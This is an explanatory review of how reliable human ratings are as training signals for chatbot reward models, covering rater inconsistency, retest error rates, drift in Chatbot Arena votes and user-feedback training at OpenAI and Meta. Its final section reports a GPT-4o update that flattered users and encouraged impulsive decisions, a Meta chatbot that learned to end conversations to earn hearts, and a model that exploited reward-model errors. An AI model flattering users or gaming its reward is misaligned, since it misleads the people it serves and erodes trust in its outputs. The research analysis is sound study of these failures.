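Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a differently worded request at 0.

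That person is hard to defend, but a rater could reasonably see a difference between the prompts in some of the "equivalent" pairs. In one pair, the first prompt asked what degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs commonly hold, and the second asked where its chief executive went to college. In another, only one prompt said that the researcher wouldn't exploit the weaknesses found in an app.

The researchers then gave each person an inconsistency ratio. They measured how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as they did in general. The steadier half, those with below-average ratios, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency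 makes the overall ratings more lenient, so it won't cancel out in a large sample.

However, the ratio isn't a retest, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Suppose a theme has five prompts about self-harm, from a question about how to keep someone safe to a request for methods. One person rates all five at 90. Another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their ratings vary equally on other themes, the second person will have a higher inconsistency ratio and a lower average, even though they may have read the prompts more closely. Some of the 13-point gap could come from people who saw differences within a theme that others ignored.

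The most quoted result is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated a small annotation project by repeatedly drawing five raters and checking whether most of them had rated a prompt above 50. They compared the verdicts from the full pool with those from the more consistent half. They describe this in their discussion as removing only the most inconsistent raters, but splitting the pool at the median removes half of all raters.

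It's also unclear which verdicts the 18.6% includes. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed with the steadier half and 11 with the less steady half. The 18.6% could be the 17 alone, out of about 91 prompts, or the combined 28, out of about 150. If there were about 150 prompts, only about 11% of verdicts changed with the steadier half.

Some verdicts would probably change even if the steadier raters were no more accurate. Those raters gave higher ratings on average, so using only them would move prompts near the middle of the scale above the cutoff of 50. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if half the raters were dropped at random. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters can decide borderline cases, but not that the new verdicts are better. They also leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

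### Judging the same answers three days later

For chatbot feedback, the most relevant retest is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants from Prolific supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT, then compared two answers to each, one written with access to their personal information and one without. These were first-party judgments, although the researchers paid participants $14 an hour.

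Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) where they had originally called the answer "much better", and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

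If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between 57% and 79%, but they came from only ten people, so the range is wider. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, though it fits the kidney studies, where people also changed their minds more often about close calls.

A simple formula converts retest agreement into an error rate. Suppose a person has a fixed preference but records the wrong choice with probability *e* each time, independently. The two records match if both are right or both are wrong, so

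agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If agreement is 0.68, then e(1 − e) = 0.16 and e = 0.2, so on these assumptions one recorded choice in five is wrong. The error rate for a single judgment is lower than the 32% rate of disagreement because a mismatch can come from an error on either occasion.

The same formula can be applied to the two-way judgments in *Consistency is Key*, where 16 Prolific workers labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts were harder than average because the researchers had chosen ones that earlier annotators disagreed about.

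| Judgment | Time between | Same answer both times | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a word such as "it" refers to anything | Two weeks | 80.5% | 11% |
| Whether a text is offensive | Two weeks | 74.4% | 15% |
| Strong preference between chatbot answers | Three days | 73.9% | 15% |
| Slight preference between chatbot answers | Three days | 58.6% | 29% |

Across all four tasks, two of which had three possible labels, the workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time. So a large share of the disagreement between workers would have appeared even if each worker's labels had been compared only with their own earlier ones.

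Errors also limit how well a reward model can appear to perform. With an error rate of 20%, a model that perfectly predicted everyone's true preferences would match only 80% of their recorded choices. Recommender systems researchers call this kind of limit the magic barrier. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, and the retest suggests a limit of about 85%.

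### What the error rate leaves out

The formula assumes that the person has a true preference and sometimes reports it wrongly. But someone with no fixed preference might pick answer A 80% of the time, depending on what they notice. Their two choices would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. The match rate alone therefore can't show whether a person has a firm preference and often makes mistakes, or has a weak preference and reports it faithfully.

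A mixture of firm preferences and non-attitudes also fits. If people have a firm view on 36% of comparisons and flip a coin on the other 64%, they will match on 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%. A developer should treat this case very differently, because most of the answers would be random and the rest would contain no noise.

Asking the same question many more times can distinguish these possibilities. With a uniform error rate of 20%, only about 11% of comparisons would get the same answer ten times in a row, compared with about 36% under the mixture. The kidney data look more like a mixture of steady and unsteady people. For each difficult pair in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, between 15 and 23 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time, while a few split their answers almost evenly. If everyone had gone against their usual choice 14% of the time, only a handful would have given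 the same answer every time.

The true error rate is higher than the formula suggests if people repeat their mistakes or remember their first answers. On the other hand, the three-day retest let participants call two answers "about the same", so a change from "slightly better" to a tie counted as a mismatch even though the participant hadn't reversed their choice. The 20% figure is therefore a rough guide.

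Purely random errors shrink a majority without reversing it. If 60% of people truly prefer answer A and everyone votes against their own preference 20% of the time, A will receive 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the votes. A model fitted to these votes will underestimate the gap in scores between the two answers, but given enough votes it will still rank A higher.

### Are people simply not paying attention?

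Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items reliably. This is their reply to the most obvious objection to their argument, that the raters were careless and better screening would solve the problem. They also found that inconsistency varies with the wording and subject of the prompt, and that age, education, politics and other personal characteristics do little to predict it.

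The reply is only partly convincing. People can pass an attention check and lose concentration ten minutes later. They also probably pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about politics, so carelessness would vary with the subject too. The kidney study is stronger evidence, because the same people were almost perfectly stable on easy pairs and changed their minds about difficult ones.

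Economists have measured carelessness more directly. Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021), in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, had people play simple games for money in which one option was plainly better. In one game, the better option paid $17 instead of $16 or $12 instead of $10, depending on the other player's choice, and it always increased the two players' combined winnings. Anyone who chose the other option had probably misunderstood the game or not paid attention. The researchers used these mistakes to estimate how many choices were unrelated to the payoffs, allowing for random choices being right half the time.

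| Participants | Choices unrelated to the payoffs | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 14% | $22.08 |
| Prolific | 19% | $4.36 |
| Mechanical Turk | 60% | $3.01 |

All three groups were paid, so payment can't explain the difference between them. On Mechanical Turk, some people picked whichever option came first, which didn't happen in the other two groups. All of these participants had already passed a comprehension quiz.

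Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Snowberg and Yariv asked people some of the same questions twice. Answers to the duplicate questions differed more among online participants from Mechanical Turk than among students. Gupta and colleagues found the same for Mechanical Turk using their own measure, but Prolific participants were close to those in the laboratory. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), however, participants from Prolific and CloudResearch, another recruitment service, were more likely to pass attention checks than undergraduates, Mechanical Turk workers or people recruited through Qualtrics. Supervision in a laboratory may matter more than being a student.

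If raters answered 19% of comparisons at random, as in Gupta and colleagues' Prolific sample, and always answered the others the same way, they would match their earlier choices about 83% of the time. In the three-day retest, the match rate was 68%, so carelessness at that level would account for roughly half of the mismatches. A game about money is a different task, and the retest was small, but better attention checks seem unlikely to remove all of the inconsistency.

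Experts also sometimes label the same text differently when asked again. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators identified techniques of social influence in texts, then labelled some of them again at the end of the project. Experts agreed with their earlier labels more than non-experts did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 compared with 0.39), but both figures are low. Some of the changes may be improvements, since annotators who learn during the project should label some texts differently afterwards.

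How consistent a person is can depend on what they are asked. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, then repeated the exercise twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions were fairly stable (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29). This is only one person, but Shvets had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the instability. People can also be consistent about some properties of chatbot answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings changed little when they later saw the same pair in reverse order.

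### Unpaid users

Nearly all of the people in these retests were paid. The kidney studies, PRISM, the text-labelling experiment and the three-day retest all recruited participants through commercial platforms, so their results describe paid raters. The three-day retest comes closest to lay users, but only because its participants judged answers to their own questions.

There seems to be no published study in which unpaid chatbot users judged the same pair of answers twice, so it would be risky to assume that their choices are more or less stable than those of paid raters. Users know what they wanted, which should make their choices more stable, but careless clicks and changing needs should make them less stable. Someone who wanted a quick summary before a meeting may want the full explanation that evening.

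The nearest evidence comes from films and music. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) examined noise in users' ratings for recommender systems, where the same person may rate the same item differently at different times. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) uses repeated plays of the same song on its music service as a natural retest. Each time, the user either listens to the song or skips it, and most skips come within the first 30 seconds. Deezer treats listening as positive feedback and skipping as negative, so a user who only sometimes skips a song has given inconsistent feedback about it.

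A listener may skip a song they love because they heard it an hour ago, so a skip doesn't necessarily mean they judge the song to be worse. Chatbot users also rarely see the same answer twice, so their ordinary behaviour doesn't produce repeats the way music listening does.

A developer can cheaply have paid raters judge the same items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. A chatbot company could try something similar by occasionally showing returning users one of their old questions with the same two answers and asking which they prefer now. It would also need to ask whether their situation had changed, because a different choice could reflect either an unreliable click or a new need.

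## How user verdicts shift over months

Drift moves users' judgments in one direction, so a large sample doesn't cancel it out as it does random errors. If users gradually become harder to please, a chatbot's ratings will fall even though its answers are just as good.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models that did not change. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became more likely to say that both answers were bad.

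### Separating the judge from the product

People often complain that a chatbot has become worse, and sometimes they are right, because a company can update a model without renaming it. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing system. They kept 106 "frozen" models, either dated versions that a vendor had published as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, or open models with published weights.

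They then compared votes from different months on the same pair of models, neither of which had changed. If voters reject both answers more often in June than in January, the cause must be a change in the voters, their questions or how the website ran and displayed the models.

On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

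The direction of the change is clearer than its speed. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and a typical vote was on a pair that stayed in use for only about two months. The long trend therefore combines many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

Arena voters became stricter, but the overall share of votes rejecting both answers changed little because better answers roughly offset the stricter verdicts. Voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024, even though a typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the earlier month.

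### Why comparisons held steady

Over the 2024 data, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. These votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters chose an answer, they chose the stronger model's about as often at the end as at the start. Its share of these decisive votes averaged 66.5%, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Allowing for chance, that share could have moved by up to 1.9 points in either direction over the period.

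Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A voter sees answers of quality *q_A* and *q_B*, and has a threshold *r* for what is acceptable. The voter rejects both answers if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the answers deserve 7 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 6 picks A. If the threshold later rises to 8, the same voter rejects both answers, but still thinks A is better.

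A higher threshold could still change the stronger model's share of decisive votes, because it changes which comparisons end in a choice. Suppose 60 of 100 votes are decisive and the stronger model wins 40 of them. Voters then become stricter, and 12 of the 60 votes change to "both are bad". If the stronger model had won 8 of those 12, it keeps 32 of the remaining 48, which is still two-thirds. If it had won only 6, its share rises to 71%. So the threshold model alone doesn't predict a flat share. Chen and colleagues also rely on an older idea from psychology, that people can compare two things in front of them without remembering a standard.

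The comparisons were less stable in 2023. During the first months, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. That period had few votes and models, so the fall may not mean much. Still, the evidence for steady comparisons comes mainly from 2024.

### Tests of other explanations

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
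|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
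| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The most obvious alternative explanation for the rise is that users asked harder questions over time. Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags assigned by an AI model, and the rise barely changed. But the public log contains no prompt text, and tags can't capture everything that makes a request difficult. Unrecorded features of the prompts could explain the whole rise only if they were 36 times as strongly linked to the date as the recorded ones. Under a less favourable assumption about how much prompts influence votes, that multiple falls to 2.7.

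A fixed model can also run with different settings, such as a new limit on answer length. Answers from the open model Llama 3 70B grew by about 6% a month, even after adjusting for the opponent, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. Its weights hadn't changed, so either Arena ran it differently or people asked it for different things. Only 8 of the 40 models the researchers checked gave answers of steady length. Among those eight, the rise was smaller but didn't disappear.

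Arena's developers changed the code of the voting page 56 times, but the rise continued between changes, and the jumps at major changes were no larger on average than those at arbitrary dates. An unexplained jump in "both are bad" votes came in the log's last week, when traffic also surged. Leaving that week out reduces the overall rise to 1.56 points a month.

Another possible explanation is that stricter people joined and more easily pleased people left. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters for at least a month each and found that individual voters became stricter by 1.90 points a month. Later arrivals were also stricter from their first recorded vote. Newcomers in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair than newcomers in May 2023.

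These two tests are weaker than they look because the log records voters by network address. Hundreds of people at a university may share one address, and a regular voter whose address changes will look like a newcomer. The tests rule out a simple turnover of addresses, but not every change in who was voting.

Seeing a stronger model in one battle had no significant effect on how harshly people voted in the next. Arena chooses which models people see, so this comparison is close to an experiment. When the researchers compared each voter's verdicts only with that voter's other verdicts, the verdict after a stronger model was slightly milder. If better AI raises people's standards, it seems to do so gradually.

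The researchers favor that explanation, which fits a theory that people judge each thing against everything similar they have experienced. However, they don't know what other AI systems the voters used. The models on Arena also improved almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. For instance, voters may have learned to spot more flaws without raising their threshold.

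### Correcting one model with the others

If all frozen models appear to get worse together, a developer can measure the shared change and subtract it. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 23% in June. Over the same months, rejections rise by 7 percentage points among pairs of other frozen models. Subtracting those 7 points gives a corrected June figure of 16%, so almost all of the model's apparent decline was shared.

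Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models. For each model, they estimated the shared change from pairs that didn't include it. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month.

The correction works equally well whether the voters became stricter or the questions became harder, so its success shows that the drift was shared but doesn't show that the voters caused it. It can also remove information a company wants. If people now need more from a chatbot, a lower rating is accurate because the old answers no longer satisfy them. The researchers therefore recommend publishing both the raw and the corrected figures.

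According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, Arena fixed the score of a frozen open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 whenever it recalculated its leaderboard. This makes leaderboards from different months easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether voters find Mixtral's answers acceptable.

The frozen-model data end in August 2024, and later figures don't show whether voters are still becoming stricter. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Arena's Peter Gostev reported that voters rejected both answers in 17% to 20% of battles between top-25 models before reasoning models appeared, about 12% after the release of OpenAI's o1, and about 9% most recently. The top 25 kept changing, so the models may have improved faster than voters' standards rose.

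### Can guidelines keep paid raters steady?

There seems to be no comparable series for paid raters of chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and dates needed to build one.

Paid raters should have an advantage because an employer can write down what counts as acceptable, as testing companies do for essay scorers. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes raters who studied a rubric and sample essays for each score, practised with feedback, and then had to score at least 70% of a ten-essay set correctly. Clear wording also seems to help unpaid raters. When an online labour market tested new rating questions, *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) found no discernible inflation in average scores over 90 days, although scores from the heaviest users may have risen by a full point after 100 ratings.

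Instructions and money don't always prevent drift. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began calling purple dots blue, even when they were told to be consistent and paid for it. In another experiment, people who reviewed research proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones when clearly unethical ones became rare. Raters who see fewer terrible chatbot answers over time may likewise start calling mediocre ones terrible.

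Telling raters whether they were right may not solve this. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, volunteers who received feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare, so feedback shifted their standard in the opposite direction. Training can also shift a standard. The review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes an experiment in which a 90-minute workshop made physicians stricter but no more accurate.

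Speech researchers have the closest evidence on how ratings change as technology improves, because they have long paid or recruited listeners to rate synthetic voices from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, had 304 new listeners rate voices from contests held between 2008 and 2020. The new rankings within each contest closely matched the original ones (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.98), but the scores themselves changed, as Arena's absolute verdicts did.

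The other voices in a test also affect the scores. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023), listeners heard only the best voices from that earlier test, and one voice's score fell by 1.28 points. The first listeners were Japanese and the later ones were native English speakers, which may account for some of the drop. Still, a vendor's raters who see only the newest models' answers could become stricter in the same way, even if their guidelines stay the same.

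Changes in staff can have an even larger effect. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a company whose reviewers used a detailed rubric to score an AI job interviewer. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the agent's scores seemed to level off. After adjusting for reviewer, the researchers found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August 2026. They could separate the reviewers' severity from the agent's improvement because the two had scored some of the same batches, but their method assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. If the reviewers had become stricter together, the agent would have appeared to get worse.

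### Fixed reference items

To detect a shared change, an employer has to give raters some material that never changes. Translation researchers already mix such items into raters' work. In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), every evaluator scored the same set of translations, and the researchers used those scores to adjust for how strict each evaluator was when comparing languages. An employer could compare months in the same way. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a later translation project, used 500 such items and recommends including some as a quality check, even if only 50 to 100.

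A hundred judgments a month would reveal a large jump but not a slow drift. If raters reject 17% of the reference answers, chance alone will typically move that rate by about five points from one month to the next, so a drift of Arena's size would take several months to stand out. With ten raters judging each of 100 items, the random movement falls to less than two points.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each participant also rated one human-written idea, unchanged, in both rounds. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the AI system's choice of ideas to the first ratings. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared when they subtracted the change in the human-written idea's score. That score had risen by 0.44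 points out of 10, which could easily be chance (the plausible range runs from −0.12 to 1.01). With only one reference idea per participant, the correction may have removed a real improvement.

Reference items also have to look like ordinary work. Raters who recognise them may repeat the answer they remember while becoming stricter about everything else. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which listeners' ratings changed with the mix of other recordings in the test, even though the anchor recordings stayed the same. An employer should therefore also keep the mix of good and bad answers similar from month to month, which becomes harder as models improve.

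An employer can use fixed items to detect a shift in a paid pool's standard, and written guidelines may slow that shift. None of these studies shows that using both can keep raters of chatbot answers consistent for a year.

### Thumbs-up data and labels from different years

A thumbs-up is an absolute verdict, so rising standards affect it directly. One way to describe this is to adapt the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing the rival answer's score with the user's threshold:

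P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q − r)))

Suppose users' threshold for approval is 0.5 in 2023, and an answer of quality 2 gets a thumbs-up 82% of the time. By 2024 the threshold has risen to 1, so the same answer gets a thumbs-up only 73% of the time, while a newer answer of quality 2.5 gets one 82% of the time. A developer who pools both years' ratings will see 82% for the old answer in 2023 and for the new one in 2024, and a reward model trained on those ratings may learn that the two are equally good.

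In a side-by-side comparison, the threshold r cancels, because (q_A − r) − (q_B − r) = q_A − q_B. Comparisons from different years are therefore safer to combine than verdicts on single answers, provided people still want the same things from an answer.

Stricter voting can still change the fitted gap between models if the developer treats "both are bad" as a tie. In the earlier example, the stronger model won 40 of 60 decisive votes. If the other 40 votes count as half a win for each side, its score is 60%. After voters become stricter, it wins 32 of 48 decisive votes, the other 52 votes count as ties, and its score falls to 58%. The fitted gap shrinks by about a fifth, although voters who choose an answer still prefer the stronger model two-thirds of the time.

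Developers can avoid this by asking users separately which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable. They should also store the date with every label. To compare this year's model with last year's, developers can then use fixed items to correct the acceptability ratings. To satisfy today's users, they can give more weight to recent ratings, which reflect their higher standard.

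## Training on user feedback in deployed systems

Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and emoji reactions cost a company almost nothing to collect and come from the people who use the product. OpenAI and Meta have both added them to the training of large deployed chatbots and have described what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the episode, first briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

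OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each reward shapes the finished model. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

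Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but small shifts towards flattery can add up. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.12, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. Neither post includes a test that removes only the thumbs reward, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy it caused. OpenAI also doesn't say who or what supplied the primary signal, so the episode isn't a direct comparison between users and paid raters.

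Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release checks didn't measure sycophancy either. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

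The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the product. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on these tests whether or not its answers are better. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their unease was evidence that the test couldn't provide.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

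In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, which is mostly about checks before release, it promised to test for sycophancy, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, and take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned an optional early trial for interested users and said it would announce even subtle updates. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still describes as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

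### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the Meta AI chatbot partly on "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add by pressing and holding on an answer. Only about one answer in a thousand receives one.

The researchers wanted a signal that was clearly positive, common enough to train on, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users who loved a 10 percentage point higher share of answers had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, since enthusiastic people may both love more answers and come back more often.

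Han and colleagues then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They used a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model would see enough of them. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. It could also predict how a new version of the chatbot would do, since the average P[Love] score across ten versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, however, so the correlation is weaker evidence about versions trained to do so.

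Han and colleagues then trained for hearts directly and compared three versions of the chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward learned from paid annotators, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on P[Love]. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No love reward | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
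|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 answers | About 100 | About 110 | About 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The plausible range for the first figure is wide, from under 1% to about 19%, and even that is calculated as if every answer were independent, though one enthusiastic user may have sent several hearts. The 28% rise is much too large to be chance.

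The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, but the helpfulness score fell in both versions trained for hearts. The researchers report falls of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The largest gap, 0.25, implies about a 56% chance that the original chatbot's answer would be preferred for helpfulness over one from the version trained most strongly for hearts. That loss is modest, but the gain was only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers.

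People often send a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that gave hearts the larger weight learned this pattern and began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Hearts had been chosen as a signal because they correlated with users coming back, and a chatbot that cuts conversations short could easily break that correlation.

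Otherwise the main change was a more cheerful tone, and heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] did poorly at separating accurate answers from inaccurate ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. They treat it as a reward for tone and style that a company should use only alongside other checks.

### Why CharacterFlywheel relied on annotators

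A second team at Meta gave user signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, which it measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much each user engaged with them (depth). It released eight versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of them increased both measures in week-long live tests, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

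Nie and colleagues took their main reward from paid annotators rather than from clicks. They trained the annotators to rank pairs of answers by how engaging the answers were. Some answers came from users' past conversations, and others from conversations the annotators held with the characters.

The researchers also trained models to predict what users would do after an answer, such as replying within ten minutes or giving it a thumbs-up. They used those two predictions only to help pick the best of several candidate answers the system wrote to a message, which the next version then learned to imitate. They did not use the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning.

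Their reason was that user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas they could control what went into the annotators' data. For example, they removed pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward those features. Annotators could also mark an answer that broke a character's instructions and rewrite it, while a thumbs-down doesn't show which instruction was broken. The share of answers with such violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

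Nie and colleagues found four biases in the user signals.

| Source of bias | What users did | What a reward model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Endings | Gave a thumbs-up at the end, where thanks and good wishes are common | To favor flattery |
| Delay | Skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer | To favor long answers over questions |
| Topic mix | Gave very different ratios of positive to negative feedback on, say, romantic role-play and image requests | To recognise the topic instead of judging the answer |
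| Earlier mood | Showed in earlier messages whether they were satisfied | To score the mood instead of the latest answer |

The delay between a helpful response and the user's feedback is easy to overlook. Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story, and the assistant asks how old the child is. The user types "four", gets a good story and gives it a thumbs-up. The question made the story better, but a model trained on these ratings learns that only stories earn approval.

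The annotators' labels were noisy too. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of answers from user traffic. When the researchers tested reward models against a single annotator's label, training seemed to make almost no difference, with accuracy at 59% to 60% before and after. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%. Models trained on one random label per pair did just as well as models trained only on unanimous labels. Random disagreement in the training labels therefore did little harm, which suggests that the bigger problem with clicks is that their errors are systematic.

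User signals did work for evaluating models. In a small study, the models that predicted replies and thumbs-up compared versions of the chatbot much like the annotators' reward model did. P[Love] was also useful for evaluation, since it predicted hearts well for versions that nobody had trained to earn them. A signal can be good enough to compare finished models and still fail as a training target, because training pushes a model toward whatever raises the score.

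### Version 12

Before each of the eight releases, Nie and colleagues had reward models compare the new version's answers with the previous version's. One reward model was trained on conversations with internal testers and another on conversations with users. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of the comparisons. Version 12, the exception, won 70.7% according to the user-traffic model but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the live test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

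The researchers concluded that training had exploited the reward model's mistakes by producing answers unlike those in that model's training data. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, keep it below 65%, and treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning.

The score that passed 70% seems to have come from a preference model, which learns from annotators' rankings of answers in users' conversations. If so, training can over-optimise paid raters' judgments as well as hearts. Users' clicks may also have contributed to this failure, since Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as one reason for keeping predicted clicks out of reinforcement learning, but they don't explain the connection.

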